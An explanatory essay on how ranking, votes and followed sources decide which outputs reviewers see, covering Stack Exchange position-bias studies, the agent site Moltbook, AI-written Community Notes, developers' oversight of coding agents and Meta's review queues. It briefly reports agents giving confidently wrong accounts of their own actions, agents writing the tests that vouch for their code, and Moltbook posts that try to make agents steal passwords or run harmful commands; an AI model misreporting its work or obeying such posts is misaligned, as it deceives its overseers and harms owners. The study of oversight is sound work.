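All these participants knew they were taking part in something artificial. A change at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, accidentally tested the effect of order on ordinary users. Users vote on answers, and answers with higher scores appear first. Until August 2009 the sites listed tied answers from oldest to newest, and after that they ordered ties randomly. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared votes before and after the change in cases where exactly two answers were tied. Because the two had the same score, the displayed number could not favour either.

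The data from Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, included about 200,000 votes from before the change in how tied answers were ordered and 2.8 million from after it. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older of the tied pair got about 45% of the votes when listed first and about 35% under random order. The random-order figure averages over both positions, so the older answer must have got about 25% when listed second, and moving from second to first nearly doubled its chances.

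An earlier study of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled pages with few answers and pages with many. The site also changed in many other ways as it grew, but Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used only data from the six months before and after the change.

Burghardt and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 to choose "the most correct answer" to each of ten questions about English. This task is closer to review than picking interesting stories is, because some answers really are better than others. In one version, the page sorted the answers by scores the researchers had made up at random. With eight answers, workers chose one from the top half 68% of the time. With two answers and no scores, they slightly preferred the last one, and the researchers could not explain why. Position bias may occur only when a list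 is long enough to be tiring.

Position and votes usually rise together on such sites, so their effects are easy to confuse in an ordinary statistical analysis. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate them on Stack Exchange using instrumental variables. This method requires a variable that shifts an answer's position or early votes but affects its final score in no other way. They found that ordinary regression had understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The data cannot prove that the variables they used had no other effect on the final score, so the method has to assume it.

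*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a modern feed. Its 585 paid participants viewed screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's page of popular posts and picked up to three that they would like to read. The posts were rotated so that each appeared in every position. The odds of picking a post were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the list than at the top. Displayed votes and comment counts made no significant difference, perhaps because every post on that page was already popular. Only 4.6% of participants named position as one of their reasons, so most people would not know that they had a bias to correct.

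When participants were asked to judge a post, its position did not affect how they rated its relevance, trustworthiness or quality. On this evidence, a low position makes an item less likely to be picked but has little effect on how people judge it if they do look at it. Participants saw lists of only ten posts, though, and none had to judge a hundred in a day.

### Measuring every item or showing the best ones

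The order that measures appeal best is a poor one to read from. Lerman and Hogg counted how many of the 20 most appealing stories appeared in the first 20 places of each person's list. Random order put about four there, as expected from chance. Under the popularity order, most people had at least eight. Under the latest-vote order, most had fewer than eight, and some had very few, because one person's odd choice could put a dull story at the top. Under the popularity order, the good stories that people happen to find stay near the top, which is pleasant for readers, but the ones they miss stay near the bottom.

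If the site leaves item A on top, items A and B together collect 28 votes from every 100 visitors, and B looks worse than A. If it gives each item the top place for half the visitors, 60 of every 100 visitors see each one. A then gets 12 votes and B gets 24, so the total rises to 36 and B correctly ranks above A. Once the site knows that B is better, it could put B on top for everyone and collect 44 votes. If it keeps rotating, it gets 8 fewer votes from every 100 visitors. But if it stops, it won't find out how good item C is, which arrived this morning and is at the bottom. An organisation that spends part of its review budget on random samples makes a similar trade-off.

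Lerman and Hogg suggest estimating each item's appeal from an initial group of users, then giving the best items the most visible places. Burghardt and colleagues propose much the same for answers, which would at first appear in random order with their scores hidden. The initial group sees a worse page so that later readers can see a better one. This tradeoff is reasonable when items stay interesting for months, as the science stories did, but less so for news, which may be stale by the time its appeal has been measured.

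Sites can also measure quality continuously. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* describes an algorithm for the music site that re-estimates the songs' quality as people download them and recalculates the best order each time. In a mathematical model of the same market, *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that ranking songs by quality makes the outcome predictable even when the site displays download counts. That result assumes that the site already knows the songs' quality, which is difficult to determine.

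How much popularity should count also depends on how many items people look at. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* models a simplified market in which relying on popularity lowered the average quality of people's choices when they could explore many items or looked at only the top few. When they explored an intermediate number, a small reliance on popularity raised average quality, but a large one lowered it.

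Correcting for position bias need not hurt a business. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) reports a test in which an online shop spent several weeks running its usual ranking alongside one corrected for position bias. The corrected ranking lowered the average popularity of products in the top places by 5.7% and used 3.1% more of the catalogue. Customer engagement and the shop's financial results did not change significantly.

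## Do votes or followed sources decide which AI outputs people see today?

On a few public sites, votes decide which AI outputs people see, and on one of these the voters are AI agents. Developers who use agents in their work mostly see what those agents produced, much as Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they followed. In the public cases, however, the first selection often comes from an automated filter or a shared screenshot.

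### A site where AI agents vote

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, works much like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts an agent every few hours to check the site and decide whether to post. The agent's owner writes the files that set its personality and rules.

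In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts from the site's first twelve days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. The coefficient equals the average difference between the amounts held by two randomly chosen accounts, divided by twice the mean amount.

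The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for the number of posts each account wrote and 0.992 for the upvotes each account received. The mean was 441 upvotes per account, but the median was only 9, and two random accounts differed by about 875 on average. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of all upvotes. When Price and colleagues left out the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, the coefficient for upvotes fell to 0.837, which still indicates a very unequal distribution.

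Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, found much less inequality in a larger collection of posts up to 16 February, with Gini coefficients for upvotes between 0.52 and 0.72. They compared posts rather than accounts, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Price and colleagues' averages imply about 4.5 million upvotes on some 20,000 posts, while those in Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) imply only about 1.9 million on 227,000 posts. The figure of 0.992 therefore depends on a few enormous counts that seem to be missing from the other collections. Moltbook may have deleted those posts, or reduced their counts, before some of the researchers collected their data.

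Accounts that started posting early received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Accounts in the earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes, with a median of 21, while those in the latest averaged 1.9, with a median of 1. This looks like the early lead that kept stories on top in Lerman and Hogg's experiment, but early accounts also had more days to collect votes and fewer rivals, and some may have had more skilled owners. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody ran Moltbook twice from the same starting point.

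Votes may have had little influence on the agents themselves. Li looked at the first time each agent commented on a post by another given agent. The post had fewer than ten upvotes in 85.9% of cases and between 100 and 999 in 0.5%. Four accounts that flooded new posts with comments on 5 February may have raised the 85.9% figure. Even so, the agents seem to have replied mostly to new posts, whereas a person who sorted the site by popularity would have seen quite different ones.

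### Where Moltbook's famous posts came from

In Moltbook's first week, people around the world read that AI agents had become conscious, founded a religion and turned against humanity. Li tried to work out whether the agents had come up with these themes themselves or their owners had prompted them.

The method relies on OpenClaw's regular waking times. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner can tell it to post at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts by their mean. For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours score about 0.18, and gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 15 hours score about 1.6, although both average four hours. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

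Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six themes and scored its author. A security breach had taken the site offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that themes dependent on human effort would become rarer after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share of posts after the restart | Li's conclusion |
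|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human involvement |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | irregular | 2.9-fold | human involvement |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold | human involvement |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold | human involvement |
| Talk of "my human" | not classified | 3.9-fold | suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6-fold | mixed |

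This evidence is weaker than it looks because the authors who started the famous themes seem to have posted much like everyone else on Moltbook. Among the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to score, 54.8% were irregular and 15.3% were regular. If the four classified first authors had been drawn at random from those accounts, there would be about a 39% chance that at least three were irregular and about a 50% chance that none were regular.

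The declines after the restart don't distinguish the themes well either. Moltbook's instructions prompted agents to share something they had helped their human with, and talk of "my human" fell more sharply than talk of consciousness. Li attributes that decline to a disruption of the site's suggestions, but a similar disruption could have affected other themes.

Li is also inconsistent about which agents returned first. In one passage, Li writes that the irregular accounts came back first and made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In another, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next three days to their resuming before human operators did. The case for human involvement in the anti-human posts rests mainly on the restart, so this inconsistency weakens that case most.

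There is better evidence that people could have written or prompted much of what appeared on Moltbook. Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

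Many people who read about Moltbook never opened it and saw only these screenshots. The people they followed on other sites and the journalists who covered Moltbook chose which posts they saw, so an agent's post could become famous without getting many votes from other agents.

### What the popular posts left out

By Li's count, consciousness came up in about 10% of posts before the shutdown and 4% afterwards, but someone who read only the popular posts could easily have concluded that the agents had formed beliefs of their own and cared most about their own nature. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) grouped the posts with more than 50 comments by topic. Groups about philosophy and identity drew unusually high engagement on average, although larger groups were about technical topics such as how agents work.

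The site's suggestions also seem to have helped some posts. Li found that posts matching the suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. A visitor who saw many popular posts about agents helping their humans might have taken them for a sign of loyalty, even though the instructions had asked for that kind of story.

The main problem for oversight is that a list of popular posts is a poor way to find dangerous ones. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts, or about 1.5%, as malicious. These included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run harmful commands on their owners' computers. The malicious posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and automation. At that rate, someone who read 50 random posts would have a roughly even chance of seeing at least one. The 50 most popular posts might contain more or fewer, depending on what voters liked.

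Votes sometimes drew attention to a real danger. Chen and colleagues cite a post with 4,936 upvotes that reported a password stealer disguised as a weather tool, which an agent had found after scanning 286 add-ons. But this worked because an agent had already checked the add-ons and written a warning, and there was no reason for the malicious add-on itself to attract votes.

These studies cover only the site's first three weeks, and activity fell sharply even in that time. Chen and colleagues found that the average number of comments on a post fell from 31.7 in the first eleven days to 1.7 in the week from 10 February, when more than half of posts got none. The number of posts also fell, from about 17,000 a day to around 4,000, so the drop in comments per post wasn't simply a result of agents spreading the same attention over more posts.

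### Community Notes: votes that have to come from both sides

People's votes have much more power over AI outputs in X's Community Notes. Volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts, and since September 2025 AI systems have been able to write notes too. Only contributors to the programme can see a note until enough raters have found it helpful, and then it appears under the post for everyone on X.

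A simple majority isn't enough. The rating system looks for notes that please people who usually disagree, and it estimates each rater's viewpoint from that person's past ratings. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe the core of the calculation, which in simplified form is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

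The algorithm computes the values that best fit all the ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term can account for most of its support, so the note gets little credit for being helpful.

Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 lean the other. Note A gets votes from 72 of the larger group and 2 of the smaller, while note B gets 56 and 14. A wins a simple count by 74 votes to 70. But 70% of each group vote for B, so its support depends little on viewpoint and it gets the higher helpfulness score. Digg's early votes often came from people who followed one another, and a rule like this would have discounted votes from people with the same tastes.

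### How AI-written notes reach the raters

Raters choose which notes the public sees, but only from those that other people and several automated systems show them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains this process in detail, using measurements from 2 to 29 June 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who wrote the paper, run Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the busiest AI writer, which they call the Community Writer.

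The process begins when X's users request a note on a post or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Based on these requests, posts enter four lists for AI writers. The largest list averaged 24,389 posts a day, and the smallest, which holds the posts in greatest demand, averaged 428. A post starts in the largest list and moves to smaller ones as requests build up. Waiting for more requests makes a note more likely to succeed but also delays it. The median post was about three hours old when it appeared in the largest list and ten hours old when it reached the smallest.

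The Community Writer then makes its own selection. Over the four weeks, 682,889 posts passed through the largest list. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note kept about 117,000 of them. The writer drafted notes for about 77,000 posts, and further automated filters let it submit notes on 8,981, so human raters never saw its drafts for almost nine in ten of the 77,000. Raters found notes on 946 of the 8,981 posts helpful.

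Past ratings shaped those filters, so votes affect the notes that people never see as well as the ones they rate. The Community Notes team trained one filter to predict whether raters would find a note helpful. Another compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.

An AI writer's record also limits how many notes it can submit for rating each day. A new writer must first pass automated checks on 50 notes. X then sets its daily limit from its "hit rate", which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total number of its recent notes. (Notes that few people have rated and that have no verdict yet don't count.) A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day, while a hit rate of 20% allows 500.

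This rule combines votes with sources, because earlier votes determine how often raters see a particular writer's work. X does something similar for human writers. When it requests ratings, it gives priority to work by "top writers", who must have a good record. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June qualified.

### Did the AI writer save the raters' time?

In June the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, but used only 22% of the ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers, human and AI, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

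The Community Writer saves raters' effort partly by deleting notes early. It checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes a note if a model predicts that it will fail. It normally waits for five ratings, but it can delete a note after three or four if the model's confidence is very high. A note effectively needs ten ratings to be shown to everyone, so each early deletion frees raters for something else. However, a good note could be deleted because its first three raters happened to be hostile. Miller and colleagues found that the model's predictions improved as ratings accumulated, so the earliest deletions are the riskiest.

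The saving also comes from choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed. That makes good use of volunteers, but it means the writers being compared didn't work on the same posts. "Helpful" is also the raters' judgement, which is not the same as accuracy. The team trains the Community Writer on what raters have liked before, so its notes could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The share of helpful notes would then rise while raters got worse at catching errors. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to check a random sample of notes, including highly rated ones, against other evidence.

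Miller and colleagues also report that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human-written note. They infer that human contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but some may never have looked at the post.

### When volunteers don't come back

In February 2026, X tried a closer form of cooperation called a "collaborative note". Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions, on 10,600 posts, that X had published by 5 May. The suggestions helped, and a note's last version typically scored higher than its first.

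Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. One likely reason is that too few people rated them. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any version, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human-only notes. If a note needs about ten ratings to succeed, at least half of the collaborative notes had no real chance, however good they were.

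Revision made the shortage worse because the system treated each version as a new note that needed new ratings. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9% came back for the second and 21.7% for the fifth. The raters who took part were unusually active, averaging 936 ratings each, and held more polarised views than other raters.

The low success rate doesn't prove that working with an AI makes notes worse. About three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so those posts may have been harder cases or less interesting to raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some information from one version's ratings to the next and asking earlier raters to return.

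### Digg gives up on open voting

Community Notes can use votes because it has extensive data on its voters' past behaviour. Digg had less success with votes when it relaunched in 2026. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the site opened to the public in January, and spammers arrived within hours. It closed two months later, after its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, admitted that bots had made its votes and comments untrustworthy. Chowdhry's *Digg* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and hired outside help, but neither stopped the bots.

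Digg later returned as a collection of AI news based on what 1,000 people in the field were posting on X. Digg chose them using X's records of who follows whom, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the top of the list. Getting onto a list like this is much harder for spammers than creating any number of voting accounts.

Digg chose the 1,000 people itself, so the change only partly turned it into a source-based feed. Readers were relying on a small group whose earlier popularity had helped get them chosen. Many of those people also lead or invest in AI companies, so they might pay less attention to a product's faults than to its launch.

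Digg's readers were also looking for news about AI rather than inspecting AI outputs. The case is still relevant because open voting is a poor guide to which outputs need attention if AI systems can cast many votes. An organisation could avoid most of this problem by letting only its own staff vote, but it would still have to decide what they see first.

### Developers and the agents they start

A developer who gives an agent a task usually sees the result without anyone else voting for it, just as she would see posts from an account she follows. She also has far more reason to look than most Twitter users had to read a given post, because she asked for the work and is waiting for it.

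Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and twelve used agents every day. The researchers chose experienced users because they expected others to find the work harder. Their findings describe what these developers said they did, and can't show how common each habit is.

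Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, and agreed on a plan with it. They also broke large jobs into smaller ones so that each change would touch fewer files and be easier to check. These steps affected what they had to inspect later, whereas a Twitter user could choose whom to follow but had no say in how much those people posted or how clearly they wrote.

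The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its explanation of its reasoning, and the few who looked at this or at its action log mostly skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that close watching seemed unnecessary for small tasks because the agent would soon finish and the developer could check the result. That reason would not apply to someone who leaves an agent working for hours.

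Developers also had some reason to distrust the agent's explanations of its actions. One developer estimated that these were wrong around 10% of the time, and said the agent sounded just as confident when they were. Instead of reading everything, some developers watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long task or a conversation with too many turns. These signs might reveal an agent that is stuck, but they are less likely to reveal one that quickly and smoothly does the wrong thing.

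When developers did step in, they often found it hard to correct the agent. One said they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again because giving it better information halfway through didn't get it back on track. If interrupting a run means losing the work so far, people have a reason to let it continue even when they doubt the result.

### What developers read afterwards

Most of the interview discussion was about checking finished work. At this stage, the source no longer determines what the developer sees, because one agent can change many files. One participant described getting an overall impression first, then going to the main features and leaving smaller matters until later. This participant chose which files to open first by judging their importance rather than following the order in which the software listed them.

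How much developers read depended on what the code was for. "I read every single line," said one who worked on parts of larger systems, where colleagues would rely on that person to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Both were following a single agent, but the first read its output much more closely because a mistake there would be much more serious.

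Developers also found agents' code slower to read than their own. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Because an agent might change other parts of the code while fixing a fault, developers felt they had to reread all of it after each correction. Collaborative notes have the same problem, since every new version needs another round of review. But most of the volunteers on X did not come back, while a developer who needs the code has to.

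To save time, several developers used the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done. If the plan looked sound, they tended to assume that the agent had followed it and that the code was sound too. Some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and in some cases the agent had written those tests. These shortcuts direct attention to the work that the agent has described, so a developer could easily overlook an unplanned change to a file that the plan never mentions, even though she has the complete list of changes.

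### What happens with more agents?

Seventeen interviews can't measure how much attention each agent gets as a person starts more of them. The Twitter findings suggest that each would get less, but a developer, unlike a Twitter user, can leave finished work waiting and start no new agents until she has checked it. This slows her oversight but doesn't necessarily make it worse, as long as nobody puts the unchecked work into use.

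On Moltbook, where owners have no such reason to hold back, the claimed 1.5 million agents and 17,000 human accounts average about 88 agents per person, although most of the agents never posted. If all 88 posted five times a day, their owner would have 440 posts to read daily.

A direct test would record how many agents each person was running, which changes they opened and how long they spent on each. It would also need to record how hard the tasks were. People may run several agents at once on easy jobs but only one on a hard job, so a fall in reading time per agent could mean only that the work needed less checking. Planting a few known faults would show whether people also caught a smaller share of them. Some agents pause to ask for approval, so the test should measure time spent reading those requests separately from time spent reading finished work.

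### Which cases are oversight?

Looking at an AI output counts as oversight only if the person can do something about it. Developers are reviewers because they can reject an agent's code or stop the agent. What they review depends mainly on which agents they started. Community Notes' unpaid raters are also reviewers, because an AI-written note stays out of public view unless they approve it. Users who read a note under a post are only its audience, but those who request one help decide what the AI writes about.

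Most people who looked at Moltbook also couldn't vote or correct an agent whose post shocked them. The agent's owner could correct it by rewriting its instructions, and would be most likely to notice a problem by following the agent's posts, even those with few votes. Moltbook also deleted 57,093 posts in February, mostly spam.

10a Labs did the kind of inspection that oversight needs, but had no power to act on the results. To find malicious posts, its researchers had a language model classify all 228,684 posts rather than starting with the most popular ones. A security expert then checked the posts the model had marked as malicious.

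## How are outputs chosen for people whose job is to review them?

Many organisations use a model to select what their reviewers check, much as 10a Labs did on Moltbook. They rely less on votes or followed sources than on an estimate of risk, which determines what a reviewer sees and how soon.

The best-documented example is content moderation at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's reviewers have far more posts than they have time to read, and its researchers have published the formula used to rank posts for review. People wrote most of these posts, so this isn't a case of AI oversight, at least to begin with.

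### From the oldest report to the greatest risk

Facebook's moderators used to work mainly from users' reports, roughly in the order they arrived. *How We Review Content* (2020), by King and Gotimer, two of the company's directors, described a newer system in which software ranked both the posts users reported and those a model found. The ranking depended on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. The software could remove a post without human review if it rated the post almost certain to break the rules, and less certain cases went to people.

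Reporting a post is a little like voting for a moderator to review it, and many reports turn out to be mistaken. Meta says that under the old system reviewers spent too much time on minor or harmless posts. Figures in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) make this plausible. In the first half of 2025, users in the European Union sent Facebook about 654,000 legal notices alleging that content was illegal, and about 19% of them led Facebook to remove or restrict the content.

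Notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved, led to removal much more often. Facebook removed content in response to 317 of 401 such notices, or 79%. Meta took no action on another 339 notices that it could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram. If all of those concerned Facebook, the share would fall to 43%. Trusted flaggers have their own reporting channel, so Meta still selects a small part of what it reviews by who reported it, although its system mostly ranks by risk.

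Meta moves fast-spreading posts up its review queue because a harmful post that spreads quickly reaches more people, whereas Digg treated popularity as a sign of merit. Under Meta's approach, a harmful post with a small audience may wait a long time for review. King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would be less likely to see reports of minor violations that were not spreading.

In the review system described in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), each report or automated flag creates a "job", and jobs with the same language or suspected violation go into the same queue. In the paper's simulation of this system, a reviewer takes the highest-priority job from the queues she is qualified to handle, whereas Digg's visitors scanned one long list. If real reviewers also receive jobs this way, position bias can hardly affect which one they open. The order still determines how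 long each post waits and whether anyone reviews it.

Waiting times can rise sharply when reviewers have little time to spare. In one simulated example, the company considered moving a queue to its reviewers in Texas. The move would have raised the share of their available hours spent on jobs from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from a job's arrival to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. Jobs arrive unevenly, and a team with almost no slack takes a long time to catch up after a busy spell.

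### Combining many risk models

At first Facebook had separate models for nudity, hate speech and other violations, and gave each type a fixed share of reviewers' time. That didn't work well when the pattern of violations changed. It then moved to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which was more accurate overall but less precise on particular violations than the specialised models. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the next system, which kept the specialised models and learned how much to rely on each one.

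Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, because a 0.9 from a poor model may mean less than a 0.6 from a good one. The system therefore multiplies each score by a weight based on what reviewers found when they checked earlier posts:

weight = sum of (score × severity found) / sum of (score²)

estimated severity = the largest value of (weight × score) among all the models

Suppose a hate-speech model gave two earlier posts a score of 0.5, and reviewers rated their severity at 0 and 4. The model's weight is the average severity, 2, divided by 0.5, which is 4. The real system has a separate weight for each range of scores. If the model gives a new post 0.6, its severity estimate is 4 × 0.6, or 2.4. A nudity model with a weight of 2 gives the same post 0.9, for an estimate of 1.8. The system uses the larger estimate, 2.4. Because it doesn't add the estimates together, a post with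 small estimates from many models can rank below a post with a large estimate from one model.

The next step adds the size of the audience, in a measure that Meta calls Integrity Value:

Integrity Value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant is added to a post's predicted views before they are multiplied by severity, which keeps very harmful posts with few viewers from ranking too low. With a constant of 1,000, a mildly harmful post with 50,000 predicted views and a severity of 1 scores 51,000. A post with 100 predicted views and a severity of 50 scores 55,000, so it goes first. Without the constant, the second post would score 5,000 and go after the first, which would score 50,000.

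Because delay matters too, the queue prioritizes posts whose Integrity Value is changing fastest. A post that will gain 10,000 views in the next hour is reviewed before an equally severe one that will gain 20,000 over a week.

The system updates its weights every five minutes and gives recent reviews more influence than old ones. This helped after the 2021 European football championship final, when people used certain emojis to abuse Black players. The emojis were harmless in other contexts, and retraining a model would have taken too long, so staff quickly wrote a rule to flag posts about football that contained the emojis. The system then estimated the rule's reliability from reviewers' decisions.

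### What the 13% gain measured

Avadhanula and colleagues tested the new system against WPIE on live queues for twelve days in August 2021. Reviewers handled about 1.18 million jobs under WPIE and 964,000 under the new system. For the same reviewer capacity, the new system raised total Integrity Value by an estimated 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

Integrity Value depends on predicted views and severity, so a 13% increase does not mean that reviewers caught 13% more violations. The score could rise even if reviewers removed fewer posts, as long as those posts were more harmful or more popular. It counts only posts that went to reviewers, so harmful posts that the system failed to send them would not lower it.

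The researchers estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new system, or 390 full-time reviewers at 2,000 hours each. Meta had around 15,000 reviewers at the end of 2021, so 390 looks small for a 13% gain, and the estimate may cover only part of the operation.

### Meta's queue in 2026

The August 2025 transparency report confirms that Meta's software still used severity, spread and likelihood of violation to select and rank posts for review. Meta's 2026 announcements describe a large change in what reaches the review queue as AI systems take over more of the decisions, but they don't describe the queue's order.

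Automation had already taken over most removals, but unevenly. These are Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, calculated from the same report:

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
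| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All types, including others | 23.8 million | 81% |

Bullying and incitement made up about 9% of all removals, but about 40% of those that were not automatic. The remaining reviewers therefore spent much of their effort on cases that depend on context.

Meta also uses language models to remove posts from review queues when it is highly confident that the posts break no rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The same report says Meta now relies more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, so user reports have regained some of the influence they lost in 2020.

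In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside companies for review. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as the final ruling when a user appeals an account closure. The change seems to have been fast. Citing the *Financial Times*, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that language models had replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

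Some Meta staff told the *Guardian* that the company's AI moderation systems misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a *Guardian* passage describing teams that had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Meta replied that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. (This 13% is unrelated to the 2021 figure.) Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better on average and still do worse in some languages.

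A person who rules on a contested account closure may now be reviewing an AI system's decision, which brings the case much closer to AI oversight. The user selects that decision for review by complaining about it. Complaints are a good way to find accounts that the AI wrongly closed, but not accounts that it wrongly left open, because the owners of those accounts don't complain.

### Choosing answers for human raters

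Developers who train models on human ratings select outputs for a different reason. They pay for each comparison between two answers, so they want to learn as much as possible from it. The simplest method is to pick prompts at random, have the model write two answers to each, and send the pairs to raters. The alternative is active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label.

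An early method sent people the cases on which models disagreed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. They trained several models to predict the answer and chose the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, three models might estimate a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a person prefers the first clip, and the person's answer would show which was right. If all three estimated 50%, they would agree that the clips were about equally good, and the method would pass over the pair. The researchers called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and in some tasks it seemed to make the results worse.

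*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar loop for language models:

1. Pick a large batch of prompts at random.
2. Have the latest version of the model write two answers to each.
3. Score every pair by how useful a rating of it is likely to be.
4. Send only the highest-scoring pairs for rating.
5. Train the model on the ratings, then start again with the new version.

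The loop ends when the budget for ratings runs out. With a budget of 10,000 ratings and 500 in each round, it runs 20 times.

It isn't clear that the extra work is worth it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method based on this loop, which first picked prompts where the model was uncertain, then filtered the pairs by the gap between their predicted scores. With the same number of ratings, it did little or no better than random choice. One possible reason is that a modern model's answers are varied and relevant enough that it learns nearly as much from a random sample as from a careful selection. The test covered one method and models of up to seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

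There are many other methods, and some may do better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025 alone. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favours pairs in which one answer is predicted to be much better than the other, which is nearly the opposite of looking for close calls. Some researchers select the rater as well as the pair. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people differ in reliability, so a developer might send a medical question to someone whose judgement on medicine has proved useful.

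None of these methods is designed to find the most dangerous answers. They may select a pair of harmless answers that teaches the model a lot about tone and pass over a pair of equally dangerous answers that would teach it very little. Because the answers are chosen to make training efficient, a person who rates them may get a poor idea of how often the model goes wrong.

### Transcripts that a model reads first

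In safety testing, developers want to find the worst outputs. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, uses one model to test another. A person briefly describes a scenario. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for signs of problems such as deception. Researchers can sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones. Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models on 111 scenarios.

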